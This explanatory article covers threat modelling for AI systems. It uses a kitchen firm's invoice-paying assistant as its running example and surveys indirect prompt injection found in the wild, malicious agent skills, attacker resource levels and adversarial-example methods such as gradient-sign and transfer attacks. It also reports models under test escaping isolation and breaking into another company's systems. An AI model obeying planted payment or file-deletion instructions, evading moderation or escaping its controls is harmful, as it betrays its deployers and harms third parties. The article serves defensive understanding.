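# Threat modelling for AI systems: how attackers make a system behave other than intended

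## What is a threat model, and what counts as an attack on an AI system?

Threat modelling is a practice from computer security. Before choosing defences for a system, its designers write down what they want to protect, whom they want to protect it from, and what that person wants, knows and can do. This description is the threat model, and the person in it is called the adversary or attacker. Threat modelling is harder for AI systems because an attacker can sometimes make one misbehave by sending it an ordinary email, without breaking into any computer. AI systems also often misbehave when there is no attacker, so deciding which failures count as attacks takes some care.

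### The parts of an AI system

A modern AI assistant is built around a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well, then adjusts them further so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. Anyone who can change the training data or the weights can change what the model does.

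A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so the organisation deploying it adds other parts. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. Its software may also search a store of documents and paste relevant ones into the model's input, keep notes from earlier sessions (known as memory), and connect the model to tools such as a mailbox or a command line. A system that uses tools to act over several steps is an agent. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST similarly describes agent systems as having at least one generative model and software that equips it with tools.

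Suppose a small firm that fits kitchens uses an AI assistant built on a model it rents from a developer over the internet. In the system prompt, the owner tells the assistant to help staff with correspondence, pay supplier invoices that match an order on file, and get the bookkeeper's approval before paying into a new bank account. The assistant reads the firm's shared mailbox, searches its files, keeps notes on suppliers and has a tool that makes bank payments. When a worktop supplier emails an invoice, the assistant finds the order, checks the account number against its notes, pays, and sends the bookkeeper a short message.

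Everything in that chain, from the owner's rule about new accounts to a sentence at the foot of a stranger's invoice, reaches the model as one stream of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, traces many weaknesses of such systems to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where information passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. The kitchen firm has one at its mailbox, which anyone can write to, and another at its files, some of which began as email attachments. A system's attack surface is all the places where an adversary can influence it.

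### What the adversary wants, can do and knows

Machine learning researchers usually describe an adversary by goal, capability and knowledge. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a study of classifiers, defines the goals mathematically. Let C(x) be the label that a classifier C assigns to an input x, y the correct label, and x′ the input after the attacker has altered it. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, so that C(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label y\*, so that C(x′) = y\*. The targeted goal is never easier, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. An attacker who wants the kitchen firm's money in his own account has a targeted goal, because a payment to the wrong supplier would not help him.

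Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities that an attacker on a generative system might have: altering some of the training data, querying the model, changing documents or web pages that the model will later read, and modifying the model itself. Any stranger can use the third against the kitchen firm's assistant by sending it an email. An employee can query the assistant directly, and the company that supplies the model can change its weights.

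An attacker's knowledge ranges from full knowledge of the model, in a white-box attack, to only what can be learned by sending inputs and seeing outputs, in a black-box attack. Defenders can be tempted to assume an ignorant attacker, because this makes a defence look better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven defences, argues that a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) goes further, adopting the principle set out by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 that the defender should assume the adversary knows exactly how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret, provided that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

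The argument for this pessimism is that a system robust against an attacker who knows everything is also robust against one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. This assumption covers the worst case and does not predict what real attackers will know. Vassilev and colleagues themselves call black-box attacks the most practical kind and describe the white-box assumptions as very strong. Even so, the kitchen firm should probably assume that the sender of a fraudulent invoice has read its system prompt, because the same taxonomy lists system prompt extraction as a type of attack.

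A useful threat model also states what it leaves out. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes an adversary who may write to the agent as a user or plant content in emails, web pages and tool outputs. The adversary knows the agent's general purpose and its tools but cannot change its configuration or protections. Stealing or altering the model's weights is out of scope. Readers need these limits to know which attacks the results do not cover, and without them a measured success rate means very little. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, because a rate for triggering planted behaviour and a rate for confusing a camera with a printed patch measure different risks.

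### Intended by whom?

An attack makes a system behave other than intended, so defining one requires saying whose intentions count. For the kitchen firm's assistant, there are three parties. The developer that trained the model does not want it to help with forgery. The firm, as deployer, wants invoices paid according to its rules. The employee, as user, wants whatever he has just asked for. Intended behaviour is what all three want, each within their authority. For example, an employee may decide which invoice goes out first but has no authority to add himself to the list of suppliers.

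Copty and colleagues propose an order of precedence for cases where these wishes collide. The organisation's policies come first, then the responsibilities of the role that the agent fills, then the agent's own configuration. (They label this last item "developer intent", meaning whoever built and configured the agent, who need not be the company that trained the model.) A lower source may fill gaps that a higher one leaves, but it cannot permit what a higher one forbids. The user's wishes have no place in the ranking, and the system judges them against it. A request then falls into one of four classes:

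| Class | Meaning | At the kitchen firm |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fits the agent's purpose | "Which invoices are overdue?" |
| Out of scope | Does not fit, with no ill will | A fitter asks for a holiday itinerary |
| Abusive | Deliberately turns the agent to another use | A fitter coaxes it into running his side business |
| Malicious | Has an explicit attack objective | A fitter tries to get round the approval rule |

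The same request can belong to different classes for different agents. Analysing a hostile piece of text is ordinary work for a security agent but makes no sense for a travel planner. Copty and colleagues built 887 test interactions across 35 agents and used a detector to classify them. With the raw description of the agent, the detector scored 45% on macro-F1, an average over the four classes that penalises both misses and false alarms. With a structured profile of the agent's purpose, it scored 79%, and its score on out-of-scope requests rose from 8% to 76%. A language model wrote the interactions to fit labels fixed in advance by the researchers' scheme, so the results are good evidence that a detector can apply the scheme but weaker evidence that people in a real office would classify requests the same way.

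The scheme also assumes that the organisation's policies are authentic, so it misses an insider who rewrites them. It does little for users whom the organisation itself wants to mislead. If a shop orders its assistant to deceive customers, then under the scheme the assistant is keeping to its purpose, unless another of the shop's policies forbids the deception.

### When has an attack succeeded?

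Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack that interferes with a system to force it to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's objective. They distinguish this from attacks on availability, which stop other people from using the system, and attacks on privacy, which extract restricted information. For generative AI they add misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. They define attacks on generative systems by what the attacker seeks to do, which works well for classifying attacks but gives a tester no rule for deciding whether a particular attempt worked.

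Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, proposed such a rule in July 2026. Penetration testing is the trade of breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find the weak points. Its classic proof of success is something like a stolen file or an administrator's password. An AI assistant can fail its owner badly while every password stays safe, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues count an attack as successful when four conditions hold:

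- the adversary has a feasible path by which to influence the system;
- the tester has stated the threat model;
- the tester can observe the resulting behaviour;
- that behaviour violates an objective that the system was there to preserve.

Whether an attack is feasible depends on the threat model. Changing the weights is feasible for an adversary who has broken into the developer's weight storage, but not for one who can only send email. The objective must also be specific. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject "the assistant should be trustworthy" as untestable. An objective such as "No payment goes to a new account without the bookkeeper's approval" would be specific enough.

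One worked example is an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. An outsider plants text in a web page or log entry, hoping the assistant will read it as an instruction and downgrade a serious alert. The tester first runs the alert without the planted text to check that the assistant normally escalates it, then repeats the attack over many trials because a model's output varies from run to run. The example assumes that the outsider has no access to the system prompt. This fits poorly with Kerckhoffs's principle, because a defence that depends on the prompt staying secret may not hold for long.

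The rule's main weakness is that someone has to list the right objectives beforehand. If an attacker damages something that isn't listed, the attack will not count as a success. Allahbakhsh and colleagues concede that objectives depend on context and are partly a matter of values, and they leave open how many successful trials amount to proof.

### Four cases

Suppose the kitchen firm's assistant misreads a blurred scan and pays £7,100 on an invoice for £1,700. The firm loses money and the behaviour violates an objective, but no adversary caused it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues class this as non-security model failure, and Vassilev and colleagues likewise place ordinary inaccuracy outside their subject. If the supplier had blurred the figure on purpose, the same payment would be the result of an attack. Unreliability can still matter for security. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply by Princeton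 researchers to NIST's request, reports that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes. An agent can therefore pose a threat without being misaligned, meaning without pursuing aims its makers did not want. This variation also means that a single bad payment after a suspicious email is weak evidence that the email caused it, unless it is compared with the baseline run.

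Next, an employee asks the assistant to draft a forged letter from a supplier. Here the user is the potential adversary, and the people he would harm are outside the conversation. If the developer has restricted such requests and the employee gets around the restriction, he has carried out a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues would class it as misuse enablement, and it meets all four conditions, with the developer's restriction as the violated objective. If nobody forbade forged letters and the assistant simply writes one, the employee has misused a system that worked as built. This is a policy failure and perhaps a crime, but not an attack on the assistant.

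Suppose a stranger emails an invoice containing instructions for the assistant to change the supplier's bank details. This is an indirect prompt injection. It is an attack whatever the assistant does, but how the result is classified depends on what happens next. Copty and colleagues count an instruction that the agent ignores, or treats as data, as only an attempt. Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish more outcomes. If the assistant repeats the false details in its summary but pays nobody, it shows "behavioral susceptibility", a warning sign short of success. If the payment goes through only when the firm has switched off the approval step, the finding is conditional. If the payment goes through repeatedly in the firm's normal set-up, the attack is a confirmed success.

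The hardest case is a real incident from July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that the company was testing for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, got round the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. When OpenAI came forward five days after the public disclosure, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

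Hugging Face was attacked by any ordinary standard, since an intruder entered its systems without permission. OpenAI's agents, however, were not victims of an attack under the four conditions. Their behaviour was observable and violated the objectives that OpenAI had set, but nobody outside had steered them, so the adversary and the adversary's path were both missing. Their failure was one of misalignment. Allahbakhsh and colleagues blur this distinction in their abstract by listing "agentic misalignment" among the adversarial pathways, though their definition requires an adversary. NIST's request, published six months before the break-in, lists three separate risks: attacks on models, deliberately planted backdoors, and harm from uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives.

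The distinction affects the remedy. Screening out hostile input would not have stopped agents that no outsider had deceived, and OpenAI's response included stricter requirements on alignment during training. It also included tighter isolation and less internet access, which limit the damage whatever the cause. A daily cap on the kitchen firm's payment tool would also limit the loss, whether an invoice was forged or misread.

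## Who attacks AI systems, and what do they want?

An attacker's position, meaning the access they have before the attack begins, rules most methods in or out. Their money, skill and goals determine which of the remaining methods are worth the effort.

### Where the attacker stands

Each position gives an attacker some of the capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list, from querying the model to changing its weights. For predictive systems, which sort or score inputs rather than write text, they also list control of source code, including the open-source libraries that developers build on.

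A user has query access, which means he can type anything, see the answer and try again. This gives him better feedback than most attackers get. He normally knows little about the model's internals, but if the deployer built on a model whose weights anyone can download, he can study his own copy with full knowledge of its internals and use what he learns against the deployed system.

An outsider who can only plant content controls some of what the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation. He often never sees the reply, so he cannot tell whether his text failed or no AI system read it. He could first try the text on a rented copy of a model the target probably uses, or plant harmless test text in many places. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same text spread widely across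 the web, possibly to test which AI systems respond. Developers also gather training data from the public web, so the outsider's text may end up in a future model's training data.

A supplier provides a part that the deployer builds into the system, such as the model, a code library or a tool, so it can have control of the model and source code that outsiders lack. Many suppliers to AI agents are strangers who upload free add-ons, not companies with a contract. Some of these add-ons are "skills", which teach an agent a task. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reported that the security company ESET had examined 900,000 skills, and that the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. That is about one skill in 300, and part of the rise may be because there were more skills to check. Tools carry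 a similar risk. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a tool server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions and that an agent cannot tell from a legitimate one.

An insider has legitimate access that lets him change the system or its instructions. At the kitchen firm, whoever maintains the system prompt could delete the rule about new bank accounts in a few seconds.

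Threat models often add a well-resourced state as a fifth kind of attacker, although a state has no fixed position. It can open a user account, plant web pages, set itself up as a supplier or recruit an employee. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND of how adversaries could steal AI know-how, lists bribery, extortion, placing job candidates and front operations among the methods. A state also has the resources to use several of these at once.

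### What the attacker is after

Attackers in these different positions can share any of NIST's four goals (integrity, availability, privacy and misuse), and one technique can serve several of them. Vassilev and colleagues index indirect prompt injection under integrity, availability and privacy, because an attacker can plant instructions to do almost anything. A stranger's email to the kitchen firm's assistant violates integrity if it gets the assistant to pay a false invoice, availability if it sets a task so long that staff cannot use the assistant, and privacy if it gets the assistant to forward the customer list.

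In misuse, unlike the other three, the attacker wants to use the system's abilities himself, usually to harm someone else. Chu cites Anthropic's disclosure of an espionage campaign in which the spies wanted the AI model to work well so that they could use it against other people's computers.

Integrity deserves the most attention here because many attacks with other goals work by violating it. The thief who wants the customer list has a privacy goal, but he reaches it by making the assistant break its instructions, so an assistant that followed them would have kept the list safe. Preventing leaks is not enough to protect integrity, since an assistant that never leaks anything can still pay the wrong supplier. Some privacy attacks need no misbehaviour from the model. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's ordinary answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in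 its training data.

### One victim or whoever comes along

An attacker may want one particular outcome or accept any failure, as with targeted and untargeted attacks on classifiers. Independently of that, the attacker may pursue one chosen victim or anyone who is exposed to the attack. The invoice fraudster wants one outcome from one victim. A rival kitchen firm might target the same victim but accept any embarrassing mistake. Somebody who puts payment instructions on a public web page wants one outcome but does not mind whose agent makes the payment.

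How often an attack has to succeed depends on the choice of victim. Suppose a planted page reaches *n* agents that can make payments, each pays the attacker with probability *p*, each payment is worth *g*, and the attack costs *c*. The expected profit is *npg* − *c*. With 10,000 agents, a 1% chance of payment, $3 per payment and a cost of $150, the attacker expects to make $150. If a better filter cuts the chance to 0.1%, the attacker expects to lose $120 and will probably stop.

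An attacker with one victim cannot rely on reaching many people, but he can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give him a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from his failures will do better than this estimate. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 may therefore end scattered-bait attacks but leave the kitchen firm badly exposed to an attacker who has targeted it.

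### How much can the attacker spend?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on how to stop the theft of a model's weights, gives a useful scale of attackers' resources. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", each defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies.

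| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group on routine work | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
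| OC5 | Top state on its highest priority | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the capabilities of those below it. RAND estimates that the most capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 operations are limited to the handful they care about most. Insiders have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but far more access, and RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but disagreed more about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower levels.

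Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept all five levels unchanged in 2026 and applied them to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. They identified 44 ways to gain access, six of them new, and asked experts which attackers could use each. The experts judged that even OC1 attackers could use several, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and tampered software components. These succeed mainly through failures by the defender's staff and in its processes. Compromising hardware was much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers.

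The scale needs care when the attacker wants to change a system's behaviour rather than steal from it. RAND's 2024 report leaves out integrity, data poisoning and any prompt injection that does not lead to running code. Its levels mostly measure the resources needed to break in, and an outsider who plants text does not have to break in. An amateur can email the kitchen firm's assistant in an afternoon, and the text could be the same as what a state would send. Resources matter more when the attacker wants to tamper with a model before its release, bribe a developer's staff or keep working against one well-defended target. The levels also count human labour, so they will overstate the resources an attack needs as criminals automate their work with AI. Google expects that automation to make attacks cheaper.

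### Who has actually tried?

Few of the first people seen planting instructions for AI systems were criminals. According to *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, earlier cases included job applicants who hid text in their CVs to get better ratings from AI screeners, and academics who did the same in papers to get favourable reviews. Unit 42 ranks planted instructions by their writers' intent, because defenders can rarely see which ones worked. It rates nonsense and pranks as low severity, rigging a hiring decision as medium, fraud as high, and destroying data as critical.

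In December 2025 Unit 42 reported what it believed was the first attempt to fool an AI system that reviews advertisements. A scam page for "military glasses" carried hidden text telling the reviewer to approve it. The scammer hid and phrased the text in several ways, which Unit 42 took as a sign of growing sophistication. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed reviewer.

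Google published a much broader survey in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, for phrases common in planted instructions. Most of the early hits were harmless, because security articles and research papers quote the same phrases. Google therefore had its Gemini model judge whether each passage fit the page's subject, and people checked what remained.

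Most of the genuine cases were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend one business over another, or attempts to keep AI readers away. One site sent AI readers to a page that streams endless text. A few cases tried to steal data, and several tried to make an assistant delete the files on its user's machine, though Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. Much of this looked to Google like individual site owners experimenting, and the company saw little use of the advanced methods that security researchers had already published.

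Some site owners had written instructions to help their readers, such as asking AI summaries to add relevant context. Google counts these as benign, even though a site owner is not the developer, deployer or user and so has no authority over the assistant. They are also benign under the four-condition test from Allahbakhsh and colleagues, which gives a better reason. Adding a useful note to a summary violates no objective the assistant was meant to preserve, whereas adding a false note, or one that sent the reader to a fraudulent shop, would.

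The malicious category in Google's scan of archived web pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave the figure without the underlying counts, and in a small category a rise of that size may be only a few more pages. The scan searched for familiar phrases, so it is more likely to find crude attackers who use them. It could not detect an email sent to one firm, and the archive leaves out most social media. The scan is fairly good evidence about untargeted attacks on the open web, but almost no evidence about attackers who choose a specific victim.

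Forcepoint, which published in the same week, also searched for stock phrases but found clearer attempts at fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one page with a PayPal link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and full instructions for an agent to make the payment. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani thought this level of detail showed that the writer meant it for immediate use, not just probing. Another page was meant to route payments to a Stripe donation link. Others contained instructions for the AI to reveal secret keys or for coding assistants to delete files, and one contained only an instruction to credit a named consultant and recommend his services.

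Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign that some attackers were sharing organised tools.

Proofpoint, another security company, published evidence of such tools in July 2026. Its *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions sold in closed criminal forums from about $150 a month, well within the budget of RAND's lowest level. The sellers offer generators that hide instructions for AI agents in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. The invitations could be especially awkward for a victim, because the calendar may add them automatically and an assistant may then summarise them without the user clicking on anything. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that every agent would process the text in one of the PDFs. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection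 Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) publicised the trade more widely in August, but it relies on Proofpoint's research and is not independent evidence.

Proofpoint also found that most criminals had changed their daily business less than many security leaders expected. It suspects that they have little reason to attack AI systems while deceiving people still works so well. If so, the attacks seen in April were unsophisticated more from lack of incentive than lack of ability, and they could quickly become more sophisticated once enough agents can spend money.

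### Has anyone lost money?

Two later cases came closer to real harm. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes two live campaigns against AI agents that the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026. One was a fake download page for a Python code library. It asked human visitors to pay for a developer key and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the sum small to avoid fraud alerts and stay under agents' spending limits.

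Zscaler then gave an agent web browsing and payment tools in an isolated test and ran it with 26 different language models. Four of them made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack therefore succeeded on 15% of models, rather than in 15% of attempts, and a real attacker's return would depend on which models people use. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the page requested, so they probably didn't come from this trap.

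TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a second case, this time on a real customer's computer. The company Forever Security reports finding an instruction file in the customer's downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes. Coding agents treat files of this type as standing instructions, and the attacker wrote this one to make them install malware and send out session tokens, which let a thief act as a logged-in user. The malware was about two years old and came from an earlier campaign, so the attacker needed to write little more than the notes. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and later reproduced it on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It could not establish how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website downloaded it without the customer's permission.

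A much larger loss is harder to classify. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) reports that a man who gave his name as Alex asked ChatGPT in June where to exchange one cryptocurrency token for another. The answer included a link to a phishing site with nearly the same name as the real service. He connected his wallet, approved unlimited spending and lost tokens he valued at about $2.1 million.

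The thieves were real, and their wallet had been receiving funds since April. They may have planted material for ChatGPT to find, or they may have registered a plausible name and benefited from an ordinary error. Alex was the victim of a fraud, but the report contains no evidence that an adversary influenced ChatGPT, so under the four conditions the case does not yet count as an attack on it.

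## How can a small change to an input make a model see the wrong thing?

Suppose a supplier sends the kitchen firm a scanned invoice for £1,700, with the pixels altered so slightly that the bookkeeper notices nothing. The assistant reads £7,100 and pays it. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The attacker exploits the arithmetic the model uses to turn an input into an answer, rather than giving the model instructions.

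An image reaches a model as a list of numbers that give the brightness of three colours at each pixel. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses the standard definition of an altered image, *x* + *d*, where *x* is the original image and *d* is the perturbation. The attacker may change every number in the image by up to a set bound ε. A bound of 16/255 lets each number move by about 6% of the range from dark to full brightness.

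The dishonest supplier's goal is targeted, since he needs one particular wrong amount. Models that write sentences have no fixed list of labels, so Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy choose a target scene in advance and count the attack as a success when the model describes that scene instead of the one in the original image.

### How tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and flags an invoice as forged when the total is above zero. A forged invoice scores +0.6, and the forger can change each feature by at most 0.01. If the forger lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative weight by that amount, each change reduces the score by 0.001. Together, the 1,000 changes reduce it by 1.0, to −0.4,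 so the classifier no longer flags the invoice.

If *w* is the vector of weights, the new score is *w*·(*x* + *d*) = *w*·*x* + *w*·*d*. He makes *w*·*d* as negative as he can by lowering every feature that has a positive weight and raising every feature that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so 1,000 of them lower it by 1.0, from +0.6 to −0.4, and the invoice passes.

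The largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so it grows with the number of features even if ε stays the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift this score by only about 0.03. This is why a model can handle a grainy scan but fail when an attacker makes deliberate changes no larger than the grain.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and suggested that it also applies to neural networks because they behave too much like linear models.

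### Finding the worst direction in a neural network

A neural network's gradient gives, for each input value, the rate at which the model's error grows as that value rises. Developers compute gradients during training to adjust the weights, and an attacker with a copy of the model can run much the same computation to adjust the input so that the error grows.

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

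*d* = ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *J* measures the error, θ stands for the weights and *y* is the correct label. The attack changes every input value by ε, in whichever direction increases the error. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. To make the model give a particular wrong answer, the attacker measures the error against that answer instead and changes the input in the direction that reduces it.

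On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method produced error rates of about 63–69% for bounds from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Making the bound 16 times larger helped the attacker very little, probably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to what happens far from it.

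Stronger attacks therefore repeat the step. Each time, the attacker changes every value a little, brings any value that is now more than ε from its original back within that limit, and recomputes the gradient at the new image. Researchers call this projected gradient descent.

The gradient-sign method has held up better than the linear explanation for why it works. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that they do not, and that the network bends more along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception. The linear case still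 proves that even a linear model can be fragile, but it does not settle why deep networks are fragile.

### Attacking a model from outside

Customers of a commercial model cannot compute its gradient. If the service returns a confidence score with each answer, an attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each input value up and down in turn and measuring how the score changes. This takes two queries per value, or over 300,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so practical methods estimate the gradient for many values at once.

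An attacker who sees only the model's final answer can start from an image that the model already gets wrong, move it step by step towards the original image, and keep only the steps that leave the answer wrong. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The attacker can also work with almost no access to the target, by downloading a similar model, known as a surrogate, and building the altered image against that. The image often fools the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between answers. Using several surrogates helps, since a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), researchers altered images to make AI agents break a price limit. About 13–16% of attacks built on a single surrogate also worked on GPT-4o,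 compared with 41% of those built on two. Adding more surrogates raised the rate only to 45%.

### Models that read images

Attacks built on open models have become much more effective against commercial ones. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three open models from the CLIP family as surrogates. These models place images and captions in one shared space, so that a photograph lands near its description. The attack pushes an altered image towards a target image and its captions, and away from the captions of the original. Earlier attacks compared images only at the surrogate's last layer. Nie and colleagues compared them at several late layers, varied the surrogates at random during the search, and penalised changes that worked on some surrogates but not on others.

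Researchers used three surrogate models to alter 1,000 photographs within a bound of 16/255, without querying the ten commercial models they were targeting. The attack succeeded in 77.1% of attempts on average, compared with 36.2% for an earlier method using the same surrogates. On a subset of six models, the success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

These figures depend on a fairly loose test. Nie and colleagues had the target model describe both the altered image and the target image, and counted the attack as a success if an AI judge scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5. Making a model describe a market when the photograph shows something else is easier than making it read a particular sum on an invoice.

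The content moderation test is closer to what an attacker would want. The models had to detect images showing illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking material. Altering the images cut the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 caught from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 caught from 65.7% to 1.0%. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. In the image-description test, high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%.

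Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy added a way to choose which parts of an image to change. They cover parts of the image, ask a model to describe what remains, and concentrate the changes on the parts that affect the description most. When they used an open model for this step, up to 93% of attacks succeeded on a commercial model that they had never queried. Using the target model instead raised the maximum only to 97%. These are best-case figures, but they suggest that limiting queries would give little protection against this kind of attack.

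Other results are more mixed. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) showed that changes of at most 4/255 can replace what a model perceives, but the researchers had full access to the model and did not test whether the changes transfer to other models or survive re-encoding of the image file. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), the small open model Phi-3.5-Vision gave the attacker's chosen answer only about 2% of the time at every bound on the size of the change, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B became steadily more vulnerable as the bound grew. A low rate may mean that a model is robust, or only that this attack was poorly suited to it.

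### Signs that a car misreads

An attacker cannot set the pixels in a car's camera. He can only put an object in the road scene, where the camera will view it from changing distances and angles and in varying light. Researchers searching for a pattern therefore average the error over many simulated views, a technique called expectation over transformation. Vassilev and colleagues recount early successes, including printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presented the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader.

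Several of these attacks generalised poorly. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a car and tried them on four production cars from popular brands. They drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park and tested 30 combinations of sign, method, surrogate model and car, three times each. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

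The researchers suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second and kept it in memory until they had driven past, even when the researchers hid the sign for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, the first attacker has about a 35% chance of success (0.9^10), while the second is almost certain to succeed.

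But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car on which two attacks worked has it.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the easier task of making cars detect false signs. The attack uses an image generator to design posters, 60 cm square, that resemble logos or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. In tests on a sunny afternoon, with ten runs per scenario, two production cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign, in 97% of runs. In outdoor recordings with an open detector, the attack succeeded in 83.3% of video frames on average, but the fake stop sign succeeded in only 47.8% at night. Of 121 people shown the images, 21% thought the fake showed a real sign.

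The posters are adversarial because a car's vision system classifies them differently from how a person would, but they are not small changes to an input, since there is no original sign to alter. They could still be seriously dangerous, because a car that wrongly detects a 5 km/h limit may brake hard in fast traffic.

### Robots thrown off by a printed square

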